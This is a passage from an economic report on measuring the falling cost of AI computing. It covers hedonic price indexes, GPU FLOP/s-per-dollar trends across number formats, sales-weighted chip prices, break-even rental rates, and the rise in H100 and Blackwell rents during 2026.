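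Cloud computing may still have been getting cheaper despite these flat results. In November 2017, Amazon launched a new generation of general-purpose machines that it said performed 14% better than the old ones for the same price. A customer who switched would have paid about 12% less for the same performance. The old machines probably stayed on the list at their old prices, and the regression gave them the same weight as the new ones. Sawyer and O'Bryan concluded that the choice of sample is critical, because all of the quality-adjusted price change comes from products entering and exiting.

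### What a hedonic index measures

*Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (Rosen, 1974) models a market in which buyers with different tastes and incomes choose among products with different characteristics, and sellers with different costs decide which products to make. The result is a schedule that gives the market price of each combination of characteristics. A hedonic regression estimates this schedule and, despite its name, doesn't measure how much people enjoy a product's features.

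The slope of this schedule at the product a buyer chooses equals what that buyer would pay for slightly more speed. It doesn't show what other buyers would pay, or what the same buyer would pay for a much faster chip. The slope also depends on buyers' tastes and producers' costs. A value of b = 2.6 therefore describes how the market priced faster chips, and a forecaster can't treat it as the value of speed to customers or the cost of producing it.

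Rosen also assumed that buyers can't combine small products into a big one. In his example, two 6-foot cars are not equivalent to one 12-foot car. If buyers could combine products freely, nobody would pay more per unit of size for a bigger one, and price would be proportional to size.

AI developers are closer to this second case, since they link thousands of chips to do one job. For them, the price per unit of speed is probably a better guide than an index with b far above 1, although a faster chip is still worth some premium because it needs fewer links to other chips.

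Pakes worked out how a hedonic index relates to the cost of living. Suppose someone bought a particular computer in year 0. A regression fitted to year 1 prices estimates what that computer would cost in year 1, even if no shop still sells it. If the person's income changes by the difference between this estimate and the price they paid, they can buy the same computer and have as much left for everything else as before. If they choose a different computer, it must be because they prefer it, so the adjustment leaves them at least as well off as in year 0.

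This makes the index an upper bound on the change in the cost of living, so when the index falls 15%, the cost of living from computers has fallen at least 15%. The argument works only if the old computer or a good enough substitute is available in year 1. That is a mild condition for personal computers, since nearly everyone prefers more speed, memory and storage.

The bound can be far from the true figure. When laptops first appeared, some people would have paid much more than the launch price for one, and a hedonic index doesn't count their gain. The proof also assumes a separate regression for each year. A time-dummy regression uses the same b in both years, so the bound isn't strictly guaranteed there.

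### Objections to hedonic adjustment

Critics object that the researcher's choice of characteristics determines the result, and the microprocessor study supports this objection. For 2009 to 2013, a regression on SPEC scores shows prices falling 42% a year, while one on seven technical characteristics shows them falling 14% a year. Clock speed had been a good proxy for performance until it stalled around 2004 and Intel turned to adding cores. The seven characteristics included the number of cores, but the estimated quality of chips still followed clock speed closely and stopped rising after 2010.

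Byrne and colleagues reply that direct measures of performance avoid this problem. The lower figure could be right only if SPEC scores were wildly wrong or buyers hardly valued better performance for a decade. This argument is convincing for ordinary processors, which have well-established benchmarks, but less so for products whose benchmarks are new or cover only some of their uses.

Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, used neural networks instead of human judgment to choose product characteristics. The networks turned the descriptions and photographs of clothing sold by Amazon into about 2,000 numbers per product, which explained 80% to 90% of the variation in prices that the model hadn't seen. Their hedonic index for clothing fell about 1% a year from 2013 to 2017, while a matched-model index fell about 3%, so matching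 can also overstate a fall. The 2,000 numbers are hard to interpret, however, and may change whenever someone updates the model.

Another complaint is that the coefficients are unstable and sometimes have the wrong sign. In Sawyer and O'Bryan's regressions for Amazon, the coefficient on the ECU rating falls from +1.93 to −0.79 within two years. The negative value would mean that faster machines cost less than slower ones, other things being equal. The coefficient on the PassMark score in Adams and Sawyer's main regression is also negative.

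Pakes argues that economic theory predicts unstable regression coefficients. The price of a product is its cost plus a markup, and the markup depends on the competition. When a new fast chip arrives, the markup on the previous speed leaders shrinks, so the price of speed changes. His own coefficients for personal computers varied widely, especially in 1998, when the Pentium II took over the market. But the index hardly changed when he added characteristics or altered the form of the regression. The best computers tended to be better in every way, so the regression could predict their prices well without separating the effects of individual features.

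That defence works best with plenty of data, which quarterly chip indexes often lack. Adams and Sawyer tested several hedonic formulas by simulating a large population of chips with the same price pattern as Intel's, then drawing samples the size of the real one. In the simulation based on late 2017, the time-dummy index for the whole population fell 1.6% in a quarter, but the estimate from a typical small sample was off by about 1.1 percentage points. In the simulation based on 2014, prices fell so little that assuming no change was usually more accurate than any hedonic formula. The simple time-dummy regression still beat more complicated versions in small samples because its results varied less.

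Feenstra and Knittel raised a different objection in a 2004 working paper. Computers last for years and buyers expect later software to need faster machines, so they buy more speed than their current programs can use. A hedonic index counts all of that speed as quality from the day of purchase, so it may overstate how fast the price of useful computing falls.

Feenstra and Knittel note that in 1999 the economist Jack Triplett reviewed several reasons why hedonic methods might exaggerate price falls and generally found them unpersuasive. Their own argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the buyer pays for and doesn't depend on a mistake in the regression. Better benchmarks wouldn't settle it, since they measure only what a chip can do.

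## Graphics chips: launch price against rated speed

Most forecasts of AI computing use a simpler measure than a hedonic index. The forecaster divides each chip's rated speed by its launch price and tracks the ratio over the years. This needs no sales data or estimate of how much buyers value speed, but the forecaster must choose which chips to include and which of each chip's several rated speeds to use. Those choices can change the result from almost no progress to a halving of cost every year and a half.

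### How a catalogue series is built

The researcher lists chips with their launch dates, looks up each one's launch price and peak FLOP/s, adjusts the price for inflation and divides. The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm:

log(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + β × year

The slope β is the log rate, from which the yearly growth and the doubling time follow.

Epoch AI maintains the best-known catalogue, which lists over 180 AI chips. A chip qualifies if somebody used it to train a notable AI model or if a major cloud company rents it out for AI work. Epoch AI takes speeds from manufacturers' datasheets and prices from news coverage and archives of hardware prices, and leaves the price blank if it can't find one.

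Every chip counts once in a fit like this, so a chip that hardly anyone bought moves the line as much as a bestseller. (Weighting chips by sales is how Epoch AI gets its figure of 49% a year since 2023.)

The speeds are theoretical peaks. Our World in Data's chart uses speeds from Epoch AI's catalogue, which the site described on October 22, 2025 as results of AI benchmark tests. Its page for the next day calls them theoretical peaks. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia calculates its peaks at a "boost" clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats.

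### The 2022 study

Epoch AI released its first catalogue study in 2022. At the time, published estimates of how long GPU price-performance took to double at FP32 (32-bit arithmetic) ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The shortest estimate came from the Median Group, a small research organisation, which corrected its data after Epoch AI found errors in it.

Epoch AI merged the Median Group's list of 223 GPUs with an academic list of 413 and removed duplicates. It dropped GPUs from before 2006 because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs and most have no published FLOP/s. That left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, launched between 2006 and 2021. Many were cards for gaming PCs.

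| Sample | GPUs | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| GPUs used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best GPU per dollar in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |
| GPUs with a known FP16 speed, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 |

The machine learning sample comes from 75 papers on milestone AI models. Its faster rate probably reflects buyers' choices more than improvements in chips. The older GPUs in the sample offered average value for money for their time, while the newer ones were among the best on the market. If AI labs moved from average chips to top ones as their budgets grew, the trend in the chips they bought would rise faster than the market trend, even if chips kept improving at the same rate. The sample has only 26 chips, and the difference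 between its rate and the full sample's isn't statistically significant.

Rated speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for the typical GPU and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPUs. Over 15 years, those rates give a 68-fold and a 34-fold gain, so the gap between the best and the typical GPU halved. Someone who always bought the best-value GPU therefore saw less progress than the main figure suggests.

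Epoch AI estimated that GPU speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, and considered a doubling time below 2 years or above 3 implausible. Cotra's forecast assumed the same rate. This is far slower than "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, under which GPU speed grows 25-fold every five years.

GPU speed doubled every 2.31 years in the full sample, slightly faster than speed per dollar. Together these rates imply that the average GPU's price rose only about 2% a year. Prices rose this slowly because the sample is full of gaming cards, and the pattern doesn't hold for the chips that AI companies buy today.

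Epoch AI published follow-up studies in 2023 and 2024, covering about 170 AI chips. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, these studies found that performance per dollar grew 30% a year at both FP32 and FP16, doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI also finds that speed at FP16 has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

### Number formats and tensor cores

A chip's rated speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven decimal digits. FP16 takes half the memory and needs smaller circuits, so a chip of a given size can do more operations per second. BF16 is a variant of FP16 that covers a wider range of magnitudes but keeps fewer digits. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the rated speed.

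Nvidia's datacenter chips had no FP16 circuits until the P100 of 2016. A year later, the V100 added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Each core does 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, but only in FP16.

The V100's datasheet lists 16 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) at FP32, 31 at FP16 on its general-purpose cores and 125 at FP16 on its tensor cores. Two researchers can therefore both report "FP16 performance per dollar" for this chip and differ by a factor of four.

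Later generations extended tensor cores to other formats: TF32 in 2020 (which uses 19 bits despite its name), FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024. Since 2020, Nvidia has also supported "sparsity", which doubles the rated speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Most careful series leave out this doubling because it depends on the data.

Huang's law shows how much these features can add to a trend. A 2024 version reports a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from the P100's 19 TFLOP/s at FP16 to the B200's 20,000 TFLOP/s. But the B200 figure includes a fourfold gain from using FP4 and a twofold gain from sparsity. Without them, the gain in FP16 arithmetic is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%. Part of that gain comes from the one-time introduction of tensor cores.

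### Total Processing Performance

The US government ran into the same problem when it restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022, because it needed one number to compare chips that use different formats. Its answer was Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = peak TFLOP/s × bits per number

The A100, for example, does 312 TFLOP/s at FP16, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The limit was 4,800, along with a condition on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. If a chip supports several formats, the rule uses the one with the highest TPP, and it does not count speedups from sparsity.

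A chip that does twice as many operations per second at half the bits has the same TPP at both precisions. Most chips follow this pattern, but Nvidia's B300 of 2025 does 4,500 TFLOP/s at FP8 and 14,000 at FP4, roughly three times as many. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at FP8 and 56,000 at FP4.

That exception already affects published trends. According to Epoch AI, the GB300, a version of the same chip, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 after inflation, but has about 200 times the TPP, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. That TPP gain depends on rating the chip at FP4, and at FP8 it would be about 24 times as cost-effective.

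### Four datacenter chips on four scales

The table below shows the price of one TFLOP/s of rated speed for four successive Nvidia flagship chips. The last column shows the price of one unit of TPP.

| Chip and launch date | Price | FP32 | FP16 | Lowest floating-point format | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, June 2017 | $11,500 | $720 | $92 | $92 (FP16) | $5.75 |
| A100, May 2020 | $12,000 | $630 | $38 | $38 (FP16) | $2.40 |
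| H100, September 2022 | $30,000 | $450 | $30 | $15 (FP8) | $1.89 |
| B200, March 2024 | $40,000 | $650 | $18 | $4.40 (FP4) | $1.11 |
| Yearly fall, V100 to B200 | | 2% | 22% | 36% | 22% |
| Time for the price to halve | | over 40 years | 2.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |

The speeds are from Epoch AI's catalogue. The FP32 column uses the general-purpose cores and the FP16 column uses the tensor cores. The FP8 and FP4 speeds are based on the assumption that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. None of the prices are official or adjusted for inflation. The V100 and B200 prices are from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether it is cheaper to store AI-generated images or regenerate them. The A100 price is inferred from Epoch AI's sales data, and the H100 price is Epoch AI's figure for 2023.

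The launch price per TFLOP/s at FP32 barely changed in seven years, falling 2% a year. The B200's general-purpose cores are slightly slower than the H100's, because Nvidia used the extra circuitry for tensor cores. Epoch AI lists a higher FP32 speed for the version of the B200 in Nvidia's GB200 servers, which would make the yearly fall 7%. Some researchers count TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, which lowers the B200's price to about $36 per TFLOP/s and makes the yearly fall 36%. Forecasters should check whether a chart of "FP32 price-performance" counts TF32.

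The TPP column falls at the same rate as the FP16 column because, for these four chips, TPP is just FP16 speed times 16.

The figures in the lowest-format column depend on which number formats are counted. The A100 can also do 4-bit integer arithmetic. Counting that format would lower its figure to about $10 per trillion operations a second and remove most of the later fall to $4.40.

The rate of decline also depends on the starting chip. The P100 cost $5,700 and did 21 TFLOP/s at FP16, or about $270 per TFLOP/s. Starting with the P100 instead of the V100, which came out only 14 months later, changes the yearly fall in price per TFLOP/s at FP16 from 22% to 29%, because the longer period includes the arrival of tensor cores.

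Zheng and colleagues fitted lines to a larger set of datacenter chips from Epoch AI's catalogue. The cost per TFLOP/s fell about 30% a year at FP16, and about 41% a year when they measured each chip's speed at the lowest precision its tensor cores support. They illustrate the 30% rate with a fall from $92 per TFLOP/s for the V100 to $16 for the B200, which implies only 23% a year. Elsewhere they use $18 for the B200. The gap between 30% and 23% may come from older chips like the P100.

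### When lower precision counts as cheaper computing

After ten years, a dollar buys 35 times as much computing if costs fall 30% a year, and almost 200 times as much if they fall 41% a year. Zheng and colleagues used the 30% rate for their own projections because it was more conservative.

The faster rate is right for a user whose model runs in each new number format as soon as it comes out, with no loss of quality. Running a trained model comes closest to this, because developers can round its parameters to fewer bits after training, or train it to tolerate rounding, and then check whether its answers got worse.

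Training with few bits is harder because it adjusts parameters through many tiny changes. A format with few bits has wide gaps between the values it can store, so rounding can erase a small change. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Newer 4-bit formats partly compensate by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, but errors can still build up until training fails.

New number formats have spread slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to search the code and technical reports of 837 notable AI models, and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 were each used in about half of new models by year three and became the default within five years. At that pace, FP8 would become the standard for training around 2028, six years after the H100 made it available. Frontier developers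 adopt new formats sooner, though. Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* mentions reports that Meta trained Llama 4 and Cohere trained Command A in FP8.

Even when training works at low precision, the speedup is smaller than the difference in rated speed. Nvidia measured training speed on its Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200) and found that FP8 was 1.33 times as fast as BF16 and its own 4-bit format 1.59 times as fast. Based on rated speed, they would be 2 times and 4 times as fast. The gap is partly because some layers of the model had to stay in BF16 to keep it accurate.

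I would give these measured gains more weight than the rated ones in a forecast of training costs. If FP4 makes the B200 1.59 times as fast instead of 4 times, its price per effective TFLOP/s is about $11 instead of $4.40, and the yearly fall since the V100 is 27% instead of 36%. The measured gain comes from only one company's test of its own product, but I would be surprised if independent tests were more favourable.

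Semiconductor Engineering's *New AI Data Types Emerge* reports that many chip designers use the new formats only to compress numbers for storage and transfer, and unpack them into a larger format before calculating. This saves memory and data traffic, which can be valuable, but it doesn't increase the number of operations the chip does per second.

The 41% rate also can't last. In log terms, the two rates are 0.53 and 0.36 a year, and the difference is equivalent to halving the number of bits per number about every four years. Starting from FP4 in 2024, that would mean 2 bits in 2028 and 1 bit, the minimum, in 2032.

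### Speed, memory and power in datacenter chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, 102 of them launched between 2007 and 2025, on the grounds that most AI companies use these chips. For each number format, they used the speed of a chip's tensor cores if those cores supported the format, and the speed of its general-purpose cores otherwise. Chips from before 2016 had no FP16 circuits, so they used the FP32 speed instead.

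| Specification | Doubling time | Doubling time per dollar | Doubling time per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| FP32 speed (including TF32) | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Memory size | 3.3 years | 8.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 years | 9.2 years | 4.4 years |

(The per-dollar column converts their yearly growth rates into doubling times. The per-watt column combines the growth of each specification with the 4.6% yearly growth in rated power.)

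Performance per watt improved faster than performance per dollar because launch prices rose 14.8% a year, much faster than power use. The price of each year's fastest chip rose 22.7% a year, so buyers of flagship chips got slightly less improvement per dollar than the table shows.

Speed in FP64, the high-precision format that scientific computing often needs, improved much more slowly, doubling every 2.05 years on chips with many FP64 circuits and every 3.79 years on the rest. Chipmakers have cut back on FP64 in recent chips because AI has little use for that much precision.

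These rates are faster than Epoch AI's. Speed per dollar at FP16 grew 41% a year, compared with 30% in Epoch AI's studies. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch AI including a wider range of chips, many of them rarely used, and analysing tensor cores separately from general-purpose cores. Adjusting for inflation, which Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't do, would make their rate even faster, so inflation doesn't explain the gap.

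At FP32, the two sources give nearly the same annual growth in speed per dollar, 31% and 30%, but different growth in speed itself, 51% and 28%. I wouldn't read much into the agreement, because datacenter chips became faster and more expensive at the same time, and their speed per dollar happened to grow about as fast as the broader sample's.

A broader sample can also give a slower rate. In a 2025 study discussed by Del Sozzo and colleagues, Martin Baily and colleagues found that the price per TFLOP/s fell about 24% a year across gaming, workstation and datacenter GPUs. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the same as in Epoch AI's 2022 study. Both studies mix types of GPU and use FP32 speeds. Baily and colleagues also left out tensor cores.

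Whether the trend should include tensor cores depends on how it will be used. AI developers use tensor cores for most of their arithmetic, so a record of what AI computing cost should include them. But their introduction was a one-time jump, which a line fitted from 2007 to 2025 spreads over 18 years. Extending that line into a forecast assumes that equally large jumps will come at regular intervals. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their own trends will continue at the same rates, since much of the gain came from lower precision and from joining several pieces of silicon into one chip.

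#### Memory

The table's memory rows matter at least as much as its speed rows, because slow memory can determine the cost of a token no matter how fast the chip does arithmetic.

Memory bandwidth made one big jump in 2016, when Nvidia's datacenter chips began to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and has a very wide connection to it. The P100's bandwidth was 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the best chip of the previous generation. However, HBM is expensive, so bandwidth per dollar improved much less than bandwidth.

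At the rates in the table, a dollar buys about 31 times as much FP16 speed after ten years but only about twice as much memory bandwidth. The cost of work would fall 29% a year if arithmetic is the limit and 7% a year if memory bandwidth is. For most real work, the rate would be somewhere between the two, and a series based on FLOP/s alone isn't enough to work it out.

Lower precision also speeds up memory reads. A model stored in FP8 takes half as much memory as one in FP16, so the chip can read it in half the time. This benefit of new formats doesn't depend on faster arithmetic.

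### Launch prices that nobody pays

Nvidia usually doesn't announce a retail price for its top datacenter chips. Large customers negotiate prices, often for thousands of chips at a time, and many buy whole servers. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price of such a chip more of a theoretical notion than an official number. They couldn't find a reliable price for about a third of the 102 GPUs they studied and left those out of the per-dollar results.

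Missing prices can bias a trend if the chips without prices differ from the rest. Epoch AI checked for this in its 2022 study, which had speeds for 1,848 GPUs but prices for only 470. The GPUs with prices tended to be faster, but speed grew at nearly the same rate in both groups. This is reassuring, though the missing prices could still have followed a different trend from the known ones.

When a chip has no list price, researchers estimate one. For its sales data, Epoch AI uses reported transactions, remarks by executives and the value of large orders, and takes the geometric mean if it only has a range. To compare leading datacenter chips, it instead divides the price of an Nvidia DGX server by eight, the number of GPUs in the server. The result is higher than the price of the GPU alone because it includes the processors, networking and other parts that a GPU needs. It is probably closer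 to what a buyer spends, but it shouldn't go in the same series as prices for bare chips.

For the B200, Zheng and colleagues' two figures per TFLOP/s imply prices of about $36,000 and $40,000, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' data imply about $45,000. The choice of price makes little difference over the seven years from the V100 to the B200, when the price per TFLOP/s at FP16 fell by 20% to 23% a year in all three cases. Over the 18 months from the H100 to the B200, the yearly fall ranges from 24% to 35%. The H100's price is also uncertain (another Epoch AI estimate is $34,000 in 2022), which widens the range further.

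Launch prices also don't reflect later price changes. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A catalogue of launch prices omits this 13% fall, so it understates how much cheaper computing became for someone who kept buying the same chip.

### Choosing a deflator

Researchers don't agree on how to adjust launch prices for inflation. After some internal debate, Our World in Data chose the US Consumer Price Index, which shows what else the money could have bought, because no index covers the specific things AI companies buy. Epoch AI's DGX-based prices use a producer price index for the data industry instead. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave prices unadjusted so that readers can apply whichever index they prefer.

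The choice of price index shifts the annual rate of progress by roughly the difference in inflation between the indexes. If one index rises 3% a year and another rises 1%, the same chips show about two percentage points more progress a year with the first. That difference is small compared with the effect of the number format. A forecast that divides a budget by the price of computing needs both in the same kind of dollars, so a budget in nominal dollars needs a nominal price. Using an inflation-adjusted price with a nominal budget counts inflation as extra computing power. At 3% inflation a year, that overstates the computing a developer can buy by about a third after ten years.

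## What buyers pay: chip purchases and hourly rentals

Two kinds of data reflect what AI companies spend more closely than launch prices do. One weights chips by their sales, and the other tracks the hourly rent of chips in another company's data center. Both show computing getting cheaper until late 2025. Then rents rose, and by October 2026 renting an H100 cost about a third more than it had in January.

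### Weighting chips by sales

Epoch AI's sales-weighted series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides all the performance sold by all the dollars spent:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

TPP is peak speed times bits per number, and dollar amounts are in late-2025 prices. The result is the chips' average performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of that quarter's spending.

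A dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A line fitted through the 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The interval comes from resampling the quarters, so it leaves out any error in the sales and price estimates.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The figures below, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, show why.

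| Quarter | Spending (billions) | Share on H100 and H200 | Share on GB200 and GB300 | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | $3.8 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | $26.9 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | $38.5 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | $42.9 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | $60.1 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Nearly all of the growth comes from buyers switching from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Someone who bought only H100s would have seen a gain of 25% in three years, while the average rose 2.5-fold. The series therefore depends heavily on where Nvidia is in its product cycle. It covers only one full changeover between generations, which is a weak basis for an annual rate. Growth from the first quarter to the last was 40% a year, nine percentage points below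 the fitted line's rate.

A change in the mix of chips bought can also lower the average. In late 2024, about 10% of spending went to the H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for China under US export limits. The H20 offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without it, the average for the third quarter of 2024 would have been 8% higher. That difference came from export policy and did not reflect any decline in Nvidia's best chips.

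#### Google's and Amazon's chips

Epoch AI prices each chip at what it cost the company that owns the computing. Nvidia's customers pay its large profit margin, while Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only the production cost and their manufacturing partners' smaller margins. This makes their chips look better by comparison. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the scale above and Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.33, but an outside customer couldn't have bought a TPU at Google's cost.

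The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance in the last quarter of 2025. If both had cost twice as much, the average would have been only about 5% lower.

The pricing method doesn't obviously inflate the trend either. Google's older TPUs were a larger share of the market in early 2023, so cheap in-house chips raised average performance per dollar at the start too. Performance per dollar grew 46% a year from the first quarter to the last for the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 alone, compared with 40% for all chips.

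A bigger concern is that Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips. It varies the price by year only for the H100 and H200, so the series misses any later discount or markup on the others.

### The hourly cost of owning a chip

Developers that don't buy chips rent them from the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) or from neoclouds, which do little except rent out GPUs. Hashrate Index, a data provider for the computing industry, calculates a neocloud's income by multiplying the rental rate by utilisation (the share of hours that customers pay for) and the number of hours, then subtracts power and other costs.

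If profit is zero, solving for the rental rate gives the lowest rate at which an owner breaks even:

break-even rate = (P × a + M) ÷ (8,760 × u) + k × e

a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

P is the price of the chip and its share of the server. The factor a turns that price into equal yearly payments over a lifetime of L years at interest rate r, as in a mortgage. M is the yearly cost of space, staff and repairs, and u is utilisation. The chip and its cooling draw k kilowatts when in use, and electricity costs e per kilowatt-hour. The number of hours in a year is 8,760.

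Hashrate Index's 2026 *Announcement* of a hardware price index gives a median asking price of $40,555 per GPU for a new server with eight H100s. This is 56% more than Epoch AI's 2025 price for the chip alone. For the interest rate, *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that sell access to the same chips, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. The remaining inputs are assumptions: a five-year life, 80% utilisation, $2,000 a year for M, 1.3 kilowatts and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

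At 7% interest, a is 0.244, so the payments come to about $9,890 a year. Spread over 7,008 rented hours, that is $1.41 an hour. Space, staff and repairs add 29 cents and electricity adds 10 cents, for a total of $1.80 an hour.

| Change to the example | Break-even rate per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $1.80 |
| Refurbished server at $30,750 per GPU | $1.46 |
| Six-year life | $1.60 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $1.90 |
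| 15% interest | $2.12 |
| Three-year life | $2.59 |
| 50% utilisation | $2.82 |

Electricity has little effect on the break-even rate, and Hashrate Index likewise finds that cheap power adds only 3 to 4 percentage points to a company's margin. The chip's lifetime and utilisation affect the rate most, and an owner has to guess both when buying. The formula also assumes the chip is worthless at the end of its lifetime, so an owner who can resell it breaks even at a lower rate.

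### Why rents can rise while chips get cheaper

Rents settle near the break-even rate only when companies have time to add or retire chips. In the short run, the purchase price is already spent, so if demand is weak, an owner is better off renting out a chip at any rate above its running costs than leaving it idle. If every chip is busy, rents rise until some customers stop renting.

Suppose a new chip offers twice the speed per dollar of an H100, halving the purchase price of a unit of speed. If customers could get as many of the new chips as they wanted, the H100's rent would fall by about half, because nobody would pay more per unit of speed for the old chip. But if the new chips are sold out for six months, customers who need computing today have to bid for H100s. The H100's rent can then rise 40% while the purchase price of speed falls 50%.

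The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that in late 2025 most of the industry expected rents for Hopper chips such as the H100 to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived, but demand for H100s held firm.

### H100 rents since 2023

The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has two series for the H100. One gives the middle half of one-year contract rates, and the other combines many kinds of rental price into a single figure.

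| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of the contract range fell about 24% a year and the composite about 35% a year. Peak prices fell faster. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, a column on compute trading, puts the H100's rental price at $8 an hour in early 2024 and under $2 in late 2025.

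The contract rate then rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to both demand and supply. On the demand side, AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots, spread quickly, as did image and video generation and the use of open models.

Meanwhile, memory became scarce. In early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels. Server makers raised their prices by more than their component costs had risen, which led some neoclouds to delay or drop new data centers. AI labs also renewed their contracts for old H100s, so those chips did not return to the market. By March, customers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 on any terms.

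SemiAnalysis helps customers find GPUs and sells rental data, so it has a commercial interest in the market. Other sources also show prices rising. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the B200's price on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour between early March and late April.

Rents kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand hourly rates on October 1, from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100, from $7.15 to $8.50 for the B200 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for the B300. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data that put the rise in rents since January at 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the A100, launched in 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

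The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and differs mainly in having more and faster memory. Its price rose because customers were bidding for memory, which a price per FLOP/s leaves out. Epoch AI's series combines the two chips and uses the H100's price and specifications for both.

Rental prices may have started to fall in November. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes SemiAnalysis as finding that contract rates for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% that month, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs and wants to rent more, replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little. He said prices for large, well-connected blocks were rising significantly.

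SpaceX's prices fit the claim about small blocks. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) reports that the company cut its rate for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It also offered H200s for early 2027 at about $5, when Ornn's transaction price was $6.53. One month of falling prices is too little to tell whether the shortage is ending.

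### Why rental indexes disagree

Several companies now publish rental price indexes for the H100. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily one in May 2025, and the index provider CF Benchmarks also publishes one. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the exchange group ICE plans to launch futures based on Ornn's index. Compute Desk (2026) publishes indexes for four Nvidia chips. The commodity price agency Platts began publishing its own on December 4, 2026, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*.

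| Index | Kind of price | Sources and weights |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contract | Negotiated contracts | Monthly survey of over 100 buyers and sellers; middle half of the range |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Blend of market prices and contract surveys | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces; hyperscalers weigh most |
| Silicon Data | Prices on rental platforms | 3.5 million data points, converted to a standard H100 configuration |
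| CF Benchmarks | On-demand quotes for one H100 | No hyperscalers; current quotes only, without smoothing |
| Ornn | Completed spot deals | Transactions only |
| Compute Desk | Bulk reserved capacity | Verified private deals |
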